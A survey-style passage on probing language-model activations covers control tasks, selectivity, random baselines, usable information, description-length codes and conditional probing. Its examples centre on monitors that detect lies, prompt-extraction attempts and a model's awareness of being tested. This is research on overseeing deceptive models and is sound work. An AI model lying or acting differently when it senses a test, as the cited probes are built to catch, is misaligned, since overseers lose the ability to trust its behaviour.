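Training accuracy and held-out accuracy can differ widely on real activations. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that probing datasets often have no more examples than dimensions, and that a linear rule can often separate the training examples almost perfectly. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, their probe's held-out accuracy at the best layer was 99.5% on a dataset about cities but only 74.1% on one about hate speech.

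A penalty on large weights limits how much a probe can memorise. Without one, training on perfectly separable data never converges, because scaling up the weights always improves the fit. Across six models and six datasets, tuning the penalty improved best-layer accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points over a fixed setting. Two linear probes with 5,001 parameters each can therefore differ in effective capacity if their penalties differ.

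Cover also asked how much one can learn about new points from a fitted rule. He called a new point ambiguous if the linear rules that fit the training data do not all put it in the same class. For random labelings in high dimensions, nearly every new point is ambiguous with up to two training examples per dimension, and about half are ambiguous with three. Real data should be easier, because examples in the same category tend to cluster, which Cover's analysis leaves out.

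Good held-out performance is evidence that a probe has learned a rule and hasn't just memorised labels, but it does not show whether the probe or the subject model applied the rule.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) extends the problem to experiments that change a model's activations. In these experiments, researchers propose an algorithm that the network might be following and learn a map between the activations and the algorithm's variables. They then use the map to change a variable and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. The paper proves that if the map can be any function, any algorithm can match any network perfectly under mild conditions, one of which is that every layer preserves the input. In the paper's experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for randomly initialised networks, and the learned maps also worked on unseen test data.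 Intervening on a model therefore doesn't solve the problem if the map is unrestricted.

### How far the premises hold

Pimentel and colleagues had to assume the first premise, that different sentences produce different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves it for standard text-generating transformers, the kind of model that most monitors read. With probability one, two different prompts produce different activations at the last token. The proof requires smooth components, random starting weights and a finite number of ordinary training steps. It also covers untrained models, so the fact that activations preserve the text doesn't show that a model has learned anything.

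They also looked for exceptions by comparing the last-token activations of every pair of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same in any of the six models they tested. They could reconstruct short prompts exactly from the activations at every token.

But activations that differ may differ only slightly. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two prompts were 0.001 apart, compared with 0.620 in the last layer. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas a computer stores them with limited precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. An activation of 5,000 numbers at 16 bits each holds 80,000 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a single activation can't distinguish all possible texts longer than about 4,700 tokens. The limit is higher for ordinary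 language, which is more predictable than arbitrary tokens, but a monitor that reads the activation at one token of a very long transcript may still not have access to the whole text. A monitor that averages the transcript's activations may lose even more.

The second premise clearly holds for contextual falsehoods, since the transcript contains enough to determine the label. It holds less clearly for introspective falsehoods. Because the subject model's weights are fixed, whether it believes a statement in a given context is technically a function of the input, but that function depends on the weights. A reader that knows nothing about the weights cannot work out the label from the text alone, although it can often guess that a capable model believes what is widely known.

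The third premise is the weakest in practice. A wide enough two-layer network can approximate any continuous function, but the necessary width may be enormous, and training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. The number of training examples needed is another obstacle. Thirty yes-or-no facts can occur in more than a billion combinations. If the label follows no pattern across them, a reader has to be trained on almost every combination before it can predict reliably.

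A powerful reader's success is much better evidence about the subject model when the answer depends on information that only the subject model has. Suppose a subject model has memorised a random password for each of 10,000 users, and a probe has to predict the first letter of a user's password from the activations at the user's name. The name determines the label, so the second premise holds. But training on 9,000 users would not help even a very large probe work out the other 1,000 passwords from the names alone. If the probe predicted those users' first letters correctly, and had no other access to the passwords, the information must have come from the subject model's memory.

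## Testing whether the probe memorises: control tasks and selectivity

A *control task* uses labels that a researcher makes up at random. The subject model cannot know these labels, so the probe has to learn them by itself, unlike in the password example, where the subject model has information that the probe could not work out alone. Hewitt and Liang proposed comparing a probe's accuracy on the control task with its accuracy on the real task.

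### Building a control task

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the activation for one word and chooses among 45 tags, such as adverb or plural noun. They built the control task and used it as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the text.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, making each tag about as common as it is in the real data.
3. Use that tag wherever the word occurs, in both training and test sentences. If "cat" draws the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb everywhere.
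4. Train the same kind of probe on the real tags and again on the random ones.
5. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

The result is the probe's *selectivity*:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

A probe can do well on the random tags by recognising the word from its activation and recalling its tag. The best possible score is roughly the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, plus lucky guesses on the rest. This only works if the labels stay fixed. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) used random labels to measure how much image networks memorise, and found that reshuffling the labels on every pass through the data kept accuracy at chance.

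Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, using about 40,000 sentences to train the probes. The table gives their results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same network with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

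The large network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags may come from a greater ability to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of that ability but barely lowered accuracy on the real task.

*Dropout*, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, sets a random share of the numbers in a network to zero at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Hewitt and Liang were surprised that it did not make the large network more selective. A likely reason is that dropout discourages rules that fit the training data but fail on new data, and a memorised word list still works on new sentences, where "cat" keeps its random tag. Training on fewer sentences helped, as did a penalty on large weights, though only at some settings.

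Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The next table compares the layers with an untrained network, which has random weights but receives ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Activations from | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | 1,000 units: accuracy | 1,000 units: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
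| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes on the first layer have higher accuracy, but probes on the second have higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that first-layer probes rely more on recognising the word, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. But the second layer's higher selectivity comes entirely from a lower score on the random tags (with the linear probe, 65.2% against 71.2% for the first layer). This lower score shows that words are harder to recognise in the second layer, which is only indirect evidence that the layer represents parts of speech better.

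### Objections to selectivity

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues argue that the control task is too unlike language to be a fair comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. A lookup table with no trained weights is therefore the ideal probe for the control task. It returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. They also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since people learn a language partly by memorising words.

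Pimentel and colleagues also disagree with Hewitt and Liang about what low selectivity means. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the large network often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." a plural name, while the linear probe correctly labelled it singular. They suspected that the network combined two facts, that the word is a name and that it ends in -s, in a way that ELMo did not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the network is more accurate overall, so the linear probe misreads ELMo more often.

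That reply makes sense if the aim is to measure mutual information. For attribution, Hewitt and Liang's suspicion matters more, because a probe that combines two facts is doing part of the task. But selectivity measures how well a probe can look up arbitrary labels, so it is at most indirect evidence of how well the probe can combine facts.

Hewitt and Liang did not treat selectivity as decisive. On a harder task, finding the word on which another word grammatically depends, the large network was right 92.3% of the time and a simpler probe 89.0%. The network's selectivity was −0.7, meaning it was slightly more accurate on the random version of the task than on the real one. They still thought a researcher might prefer a network here, because the simpler probe may be unable to extract some of the information about sentence structure.

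Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where selectivity and another test disagree. Their probe is a string of trained vectors placed before the text, which prompts the subject model, GPT-2, to produce the label without a separate classifier. They compared it with ordinary probes on part-of-speech tagging, then repeated the real task on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

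| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |
| Network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |

The prompt has the worst selectivity of the three. But on the untrained model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it learns very little by itself.

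Li and colleagues traced the conflict to the assumption that only the probe contributes to success on a control task. On untrained GPT-2, accuracy on the random tags fell to 45.71% for the network and 7.66% for the prompt. A control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. If the subject model makes words easy to recognise, a probe can memorise their labels more easily.

The prompt's low score on the untrained model is also ambiguous, because the prompt works through GPT-2's own layers, and randomising them disables most of the computation that the probe relies on. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but leave the question open.

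### What an untrained network adds

A control task keeps the subject model and changes the labels. The random-network baseline instead trains the probe on the real labels, using activations from a subject model with random weights. These activations still preserve the text, so the baseline shows how much of the task the probe can do when the subject model has learned nothing.

An untrained network can be a hard baseline to beat. With ELMo, the large probe scored 97.1% on the untrained network and 97.0% on the trained model's second layer. However, the probe memorised random tags more easily from the untrained network, so it may have relied on word identity there and on something ELMo had learned in the second layer. The similar scores therefore may not mean that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang also cite earlier work by Zhang and Bowman, who found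 that trained models clearly outperformed untrained ones when the probe had fewer training examples.

The result also depends on which parts a researcher randomises. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but used an untrained network on top of them, which made words easier to recognise than ELMo's own layers did. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, which made words harder to recognise. A trained model can therefore beat a fully random one by keeping the text more readable, without computing the answer.

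Zhu and Rudzicz concluded that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls. But the GPT-2 results show that a test with random labels and a test with a random network can rank probes in opposite orders, although a random network is not quite the same as random representations.

A partly trained model can give a more specific comparison. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They trained linear probes to predict how much of a task remained. The probes did much better on models trained with robot data than on the general vision-language model those models were built on. Further training on the test tasks made little difference, so the improvement seems to come from the large-scale robot training.

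### Why transcripts need different controls

Word-level control tasks work because words repeat. A probe that has learned the random tag of "cat" can use it thousands of times in the test sentences. Long transcripts rarely repeat, so if each one gets its own random binary label, probes of every size score about 50% on new transcripts, and selectivity is just accuracy minus 50 percentage points.

Several papers report this kind of control. *The Model's Tell* (2026) describes probes that detect attempts to extract confidential text, such as a system prompt, from a model. Shuffling the training labels lowered the AUROC to between 0.50 and 0.52 on every test set for system prompts. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 models sorted examples into three classes with 69% to 91% accuracy. With shuffled labels, every probe scored between 32% and 35%.

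*The Model's Tell* draws too strong a conclusion when it presents its result as evidence that the probes had not memorised particular samples, because a lookup table containing every training example would also have scored about 0.50. Shuffling can, however, reveal a flaw in the evaluation or a lucky result on a small dataset.

For the second purpose, the researcher has to shuffle many times and retrain the probe each time. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that retraining captures how much the fitted probe varies, which resampling the results does not. A thousand shuffles for 25 sets of activations and five training splits would require 125,000 probes. For a probe fitted by linear regression, an algebraic shortcut reduces the work to seconds on a laptop, but it doesn't apply to the logistic probes that most monitors use.

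*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a weaker control, which does not measure how much a trained probe can memorise. The researchers scored examples along random directions in the activations of six models, rather than training a probe on false labels. The average AUROC was about 0.5 at every layer, but it would be 0.5 in any case, because each direction is as likely as its opposite and their AUROCs add up to 1. The narrow spread around 0.5 is more informative, since it shows that an arbitrary direction does not separate the two classes.

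### Random labels for groups

To measure memorisation in transcripts, a researcher has to find something that repeats, such as a scenario, a data source, a follow-up question or a position in the text. The researcher then groups the examples by it, gives each group one random label, and puts members of every group in both the training and the test data.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' training set has several such groups. It combines 28 families of data, each with at most 8,000 transcripts, and many transcripts share a follow-up question from a fixed set. A control with one random label per family would show whether a probe can recognise which family a transcript came from. That would be a problem if lies were more common in some families than in others. A control with one random label per original conversation would be harder to learn and would test whether the probe can memorise particular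 conversations.

Repeats can also occur by accident. *PRISM* (2026) examines a probe that Abdelnabi and Salem published in 2025 to detect when a model's reasoning shows awareness of being tested. In the data split that the released code produces, 194 of the 685 positive test examples also appear word for word in the training set. For 676 of all 1,370 test examples, the training set contains the same prompt with its framing switched from real to hypothetical or the reverse. Both overlaps could inflate a probe's score, although a text-only classifier did equally well without them.

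The random labels also need the same proportions as the real ones. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each of 191 questions about images a random answer from A to D, chosen with equal probability. Selectivity was above 25 points at one place in the models and below 10 at another. A was the correct answer to 71 of the questions, so a probe that always answered A would score 37% on the real labels and about 25% on the random ones. Its selectivity would be 12 points without using any information from the model. Hewitt and Liang avoided this by drawing random tags in the same proportions as the real tags.

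Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used position as the group. They took an activation from a model's written reasoning and inserted it into a run where the same model had to answer immediately. A linear probe had to predict whether this would lead to the correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by estimating the position. They trained two control probes to check for this:

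- For one, every activation at a given position had the same random label, whichever question it came from. The probe could learn these labels only by recognising the position.
- For the other, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position kept its success rate, but the label no longer depended on the question.

The table shows the average AUROC over 25 tasks.

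| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The probes could recognise positions to some extent, but position alone explains little of their success. The exception was a set of questions about causes, on which the Qwen probe scored only 0.524, 0.021 below the control with random labels and 0.042 above the control with shuffled labels.

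*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks that track a changing state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It gives each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence, which preserves any pattern that depends on position. Control probes trained on these swapped labels scored almost exactly what position alone would allow, about 50% on the odd-or-even task, while the real probes scored over 99.9%.

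In medical data, the natural group is the patient. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) shuffled diagnoses between participants and retrained the probe 100 times. A probe that separated people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people scored 0.860, against an average of 0.507 after shuffling. For Alzheimer's disease against frontotemporal dementia, the probe scored 0.670 and the shuffled average was 0.517. The shuffled scores varied so much that about one in ten would be expected to reach 0.670, so this result could be luck.

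Another approach is to keep whole groups out of the training data, so that memorising doesn't help. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested its probes on entire types of scenario left out of training. It also randomly compressed each activation to 64 numbers to see how a probe with much less information would compare.

### An illustrative example with two deception probes

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has 20,000 scenarios with five transcripts each. The subject model lies in every transcript of half the scenarios and in none of the others. The researcher trains two probes, a linear one (probe A) and a large network (probe B), on four transcripts from each scenario and tests them on the fifth. Both classify 92% of the test transcripts correctly.

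The researcher then flips a coin for each scenario, labels all five of its transcripts with the result, and retrains both probes. Finally, the researcher trains the probes on the real labels of 16,000 scenarios and tests them on transcripts from the other 4,000.

| Probe | Lie or honest | Coin flips | Selectivity | Lie or honest, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (linear) | 92% | 68% | 24 | 90% |
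| B (large network) | 92% | 90% | 2 | 70% |

Probe B can recognise a scenario and recall an arbitrary label for it 90% of the time. Since the model's honesty depends only on the scenario, B could score about 90% on the real task from memory alone. B's low selectivity shows that memorisation could explain its score, but not that it does. The last column shows that it does in this case, because B loses most of its advantage over guessing when the scenarios are new.

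If B had scored 91% on the new scenarios, it would have learned a general rule even though it could memorise. Rejecting it for its low selectivity would then have been a mistake, at least for a monitor used only to catch lies.

### Varying the probe's capacity

A *capacity sweep* trains probes of many sizes, rather than just two, on both the real and the control labels. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this with networks of up to 1,024 hidden units and found a large gap between performance on true and shuffled labels, even for the largest network.

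They had shuffled the labels across all activations, so no probe of any size could predict them for new episodes, and a large gap between real-task and control accuracy on those episodes is unsurprising. A sweep over probe sizes would be more informative if each group had a fixed control label, because the control score could then rise with capacity. The researcher could choose a size at which accuracy on the real task has levelled off but the control score is still low, much as Hewitt and Liang did with 10 hidden units.

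*Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes judging representations by the whole trade-off between probe accuracy and probe complexity. The comparison includes only probes that no other probe beats on both simplicity and accuracy. One representation is better than another if its probes reach the same accuracy with less complexity.

### Why high selectivity isn't attribution

Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. This is a reasonable claim about how easily a probe can extract the property, but not about what the subject model computed.

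The first subject model in the XOR example never compares the document with the reply, but the quadratic probe with one squared score still detects every disagreement. Suppose the model's activations also identify which of 100,000 documents it has read, and a control task gives each document one random label. The probe has about 10,000 weights, far too few to memorise 100,000 random labels, so it might score around 60% on the control task. Its selectivity would be about 40 points, although the probe made every comparison itself.

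A selective probe may also be reading a copy of the input. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the system prompt states a secret bit, and a probe recovers it with an AUROC of 1.000. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have found a retained copy of the prompt rather than something the model computed.

Control tasks with random labels can't expose a misleading pattern in the real labels. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes linear probes meant to distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. When researchers put ordinary requests into a benchmark format, the probes classified more than 94% of them as tests. Format is a simple, consistent cue, so a probe can learn it without memorising anything. The problem went away when the researchers trained new probes on data in which format no longer predicted the label.

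Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar weakness in their progress probe. On the layer where they had run the capacity sweep, a linear probe accounted for 95% of the variation in progress. But when they kept the images the same and switched the instruction from putting a pear on the plate to putting an apple there, the probe's output barely changed. It had probably learned to judge progress from the images alone. They then trained a probe on a later layer with examples of changed instructions. This probe responded to the instruction, but it accounted for only 33% of the variation.

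## Measuring how easily a property can be extracted

Selectivity measures how well a probe memorises, so it gives only indirect evidence of how easily the probe can extract the real property. Later methods measure ease of extraction directly, mostly in bits. They measure how much information about a label a particular kind of probe can extract from the activations, or how many examples it needs before it predicts well.

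### Usable information

Mutual information can't measure how easily a property can be extracted, because it puts no limit on the reader's computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In standard information theory, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to anyone else.

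Xu and colleagues therefore fix a class of readers $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes, and ask how well the best reader in that class can predict the label. A reader $f$ that sees activations $z$ gives a probability $f[z](y)$ to the correct label $y$ and pays a penalty of $-\log_2 f[z](y)$ bits. The lowest average penalty that the class can reach or approach is

$$H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\right]$$

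*Usable information*, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the amount by which seeing the activations lowers this penalty:

$$I_\mathcal{V}(Z \to Y) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid Z)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for a predictor that receives no input. If half of all transcripts contain a lie, its best prediction gives each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. If the best linear probe has an average loss of 0.3 bits, the activations contain 0.7 bits that linear probes can use. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that estimating this quantity takes only two trained models, one with the input and one without.

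The class must include readers that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative. If the class contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller class, usable information equals mutual information minus the $D$ in Zhu and Rudzicz's equation, computed for the best reader in the class.

The XOR example shows the difference. The table gives the information, in bits, about whether the document and the reply disagree, assuming the four cases are equally common.

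| Activations hold | Mutual information | Usable by linear readers | Usable by quadratic readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a$, $b$ and $d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A linear reader of $a$ and $b$ can classify three of the four cases correctly, but its usable information is still zero. Any benefit from higher confidence on those three is offset by at least as large a loss on the fourth, so it does best by giving every case a probability of 0.5.

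If a subject model starts with $a$ and $b$ and computes $d$, the mutual information stays at 1 bit while the information that a linear reader can use rises from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that there is no real conflict, because the computation only makes existing information more usable and creates none. A rise from one layer to the next therefore suggests that the network has done some work the reader could not do. That work need not result from training, since linear probes also did better on later layers of Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network.

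Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the estimation error. This limit is larger for richer classes of readers, and it typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

### Description length

Usable information depends on the best reader in a class, regardless of how many examples researchers would need to find it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes this effort. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and that she has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In their *online code*, the two agree beforehand on a probe's architecture, starting weights and training procedure. They then proceed as follows:

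1. Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on that block.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to send the next block. A label to which the probe gives a probability of $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
4. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far, and repeat the last two steps until Bob has every label.

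If the first block holds $m$ of the $n$ labels and $q_j$ is the probe in use when Alice sends label $j$, the total length is

$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j=m+1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_j \mid z_j)}$$

Alice never sends the probe's weights, because Bob can train an identical probe.

An invented example uses 800 transcripts labeled as lies or honest answers, and the same transcripts with random but learnable control labels. For simplicity, the probe gives the same probability to every correct label within a block.

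| Transcripts | Probe trained on | Real labels: probability | Real labels: bits | Control labels: probability | Control labels: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 201–400 | first 200 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.60 | 147 |
| 401–800 | first 400 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.80 | 129 |
| Total | | | 192 | | 476 |

Without a probe, encoding either set of labels would take 800 bits. The probes trained on all 800 transcripts perform equally well if each gives the correct label a probability of 0.95. But the code for the control labels is still about two and a half times as long, because the probe needed far more examples to learn them.

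Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units as the probe. The table gives accuracy in percent and the length of the online code in thousands of bits.

| Activations from | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Code: real tags | Code: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
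| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, presumably because a word's random tag never changes with the sentence. But the random tags took 75% more bits to encode than the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags in eight, whereas the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. The random seed also affected which of the first and second layers had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter code.

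Code length also separated trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy did. For the grammatical relation between two words, accuracy was 94.0% on ELMo's first layer and 90.3% on a version with random weights above the word vectors. The code lengths were 74,000 and 106,000 bits, respectively.

Voita and Titov interpret part of the total as the bits needed to describe the probe itself. To calculate that part, they subtract the bits needed to encode the labels if the final probe were already known. In the invented example, encoding all 800 labels with the final probe would take 59 bits, which leaves 133 bits for the probe on the real labels and 417 on the control labels. This interpretation was only an intuition at first, since Alice sends only encoded labels, not weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the difference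 is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, provided the model fits its training labels almost perfectly.

A second method, the *variational code*, sends the probe explicitly. Alice describes each weight only as precisely as the task requires, so a probe that needs few precise weights is cheap. With $\alpha$ as the distribution of weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance and $\beta$ as the distribution after training, the length is

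$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_w(y_j \mid z_j)}\Big]$$

where $q_w$ is the probe with weights $w$, and the first term measures how far training has moved the weights from the agreed distribution. Training this way also removes unnecessary units. On ELMo's first layer, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random tags. The two codes gave similar results, which suggests that needing few examples and needing a small probe reflect the same regularity in the activations.

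### Information from a limited number of examples

A code for more labels is longer, so description length grows without limit as the dataset grows. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, show that the part attributed to the probe can also grow without limit. They prefer to ask how much a reader gains from the activations after training on a given number of examples:

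$$I_N(Z \to Y) = H_N(Y) - H_N(Y \mid Z)$$

Here $H_N$ is the average penalty on new data for a reader that starts with prior beliefs about the task and updates them on $N$ examples. They call the quantity above *Bayesian mutual information*. With suitable priors, it is zero before the reader has seen any examples. As $N$ grows without limit, it approaches usable information, or mutual information if the class of readers includes the true relationship. The online code adds up the penalties along such a learning curve, while Bayesian mutual information measures how much the activations help at each point on it.

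Unlike usable information, this quantity can be negative. When Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on few examples of grammatical relations in English, the probes predicted worse from the vectors of BERT and similar models than guessing from label frequencies would have. The probes had overfitted the large vectors. The smaller fastText vectors helped even with little data. An auditor with a few dozen confirmed lies could face the same problem, and a negative result would then be weak evidence about whether the activations contain the information.

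### What activations add to the text

A probe may get most of its score from cues that are just as easy to find in the text. One check is to train a second, baseline probe on text features and subtract its score from the first probe's. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that this difference can be misleading when the activations and the text features contain different information. Suppose a layer encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't settle it. Such words are fairly rare, so a probe on this layer would score lower than a baseline probe on the word vectors. The difference would be negative even though the layer contains information that the word vectors lack.

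*Conditional probing* instead gives one probe both the baseline $B$ and the activations $Z$, and gives another probe of the same kind the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The result estimates the usable information that the activations add:

$$I_\mathcal{V}(Z \to Y \mid B) = \ell_B - \ell_{B,Z}$$

where $\ell_B$ is the lowest average penalty that the class can reach with the baseline alone, and $\ell_{B,Z}$ is the lowest it can reach with both.

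Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to test the suspicion that probes on ELMo's first layer rely more on recognising the word. With ELMo's word vectors as the baseline, simple subtraction gave the first layer 0.20 bits and the second 0.16 on broad parts of speech. Conditional probing gave them 0.22 and 0.20. Word identity therefore explained about half of the gap, but the results did not show that the second layer was better, although its higher selectivity had suggested it was.

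For a monitor, the baseline can be a set of text features, such as word counts or the output of a text classifier. Suppose that half of the transcripts contain a lie, and that linear classifiers trained to detect the lies have an average loss of 0.50 bits with the text features, 0.55 with the activations and 0.35 with both. Conditional probing compares the loss with both to the loss with the text features alone, so it credits the activations with adding 0.15 bits. Comparing the activations alone with the text features would not reveal this contribution, because the loss with the activations is 0.05 bits higher.

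This gain depends on the reader. If the text features are $a$ and $b$ and the activations hold $d$, the activations add 1 bit for a linear reader and nothing for a quadratic reader, which can compute $d$ from the text features. The gain also depends on how complete the baseline text features are. If they include only $a$ and the activations hold $b$, a quadratic reader gains 1 bit from the activations, even though the subject model has only copied $b$ from the text.

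In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) found a case of this dependence in Othello-GPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs, so the current board depends on more than who placed each disc. Garg trained linear readers to predict the state of each square and used disc placement without flips as the baseline.

| Label for each square | Baseline alone | Baseline and activations |
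|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.768 | 0.767 |
| Player to move, opponent or empty | 0.808 | 0.989 |

The activations greatly improved predictions of whose disc it was but did not improve predictions of its colour. A disc's colour is an XOR of whose disc it is and which player is to move, which could explain why linear probes failed. Nonlinear probes on the activations recovered some of the colour information, reaching an accuracy of 0.89.

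The gain from a model's activations can shrink on new data even when the model's representation hasn't become worse. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for how much the studies' true effects differed. When random error in the studies became the main source of variation, the additional share of variance that the activations explained fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The most that a linear reader of the full input could add also fell, from 0.66 to 0.36, so the model still captured nearly all of what was available. A monitor's activations might likewise add less on a new kind of conversation because those conversations contain less evidence about the label.

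Garg also compared published probes with classifiers that saw only *n-grams*, which are short sequences of letters or words. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. The n-gram classifiers reached 92% to 98%. The wording revealed these attributes because the conversations came from language models playing users who had them, so the probes' accuracy can't show whether the model represents its user. Probes for truth had a clearer advantage over text classifiers. In judging whether Spanish–English translations were true, the published probes scored 97%, while text classifiers trained on comparisons of numbers scored 49%.

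### How powerful should a probe be?

All of these measures require a choice of reader. Alain and Bengio argue for linear probes because the last layer of a network is usually a linear classifier, so the earlier layers should arrange information in a form that a linear reader can use. This argument is weaker for the middle layers, which other components read. Choosing probes for their simplicity alone also favours trivial representations. *Pareto Probing* tested *one-hot* vectors, which only identify a word, with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, linear probes of every complexity predicted parts of speech more accurately from one-hot and fastText vectors than from BERT. Taken at face value, this would mean that BERT encodes less grammar than vectors that only identify words.

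The case for using the strongest possible probe is that a restricted one may miss information that is present but hard to extract. In the limit, however, the strongest probe can't tell apart representations that preserve the text, so Hewitt and colleagues consider mutual information the wrong goal for probing. In their view, a representation is useful because it saves work for whatever reads it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats the amount of information and the ease of extraction as different things to measure.

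*Pareto Probing* compares whole frontiers of accuracy and simplicity, so it doesn't have to choose a single level of complexity. It summarises each frontier by the area under it, called the *hypervolume*. The paper measures a network's complexity by how accurately it can fit its own training data after the labels are shuffled. For reconstructing the grammatical structure of a whole sentence, the hypervolumes in English were 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. In Marathi, fastText scored slightly higher than BERT, at 0.27 compared with 0.25.

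The frontier still depends on how researchers measure complexity. For a linear probe, they could count the independent directions it uses or measure the size of its weights, and the paper acknowledges that no definition is settled. Pimentel and Cotterell also dispute the view that part-of-speech tagging is too easy a test, because the task is hard when the probe has few examples.

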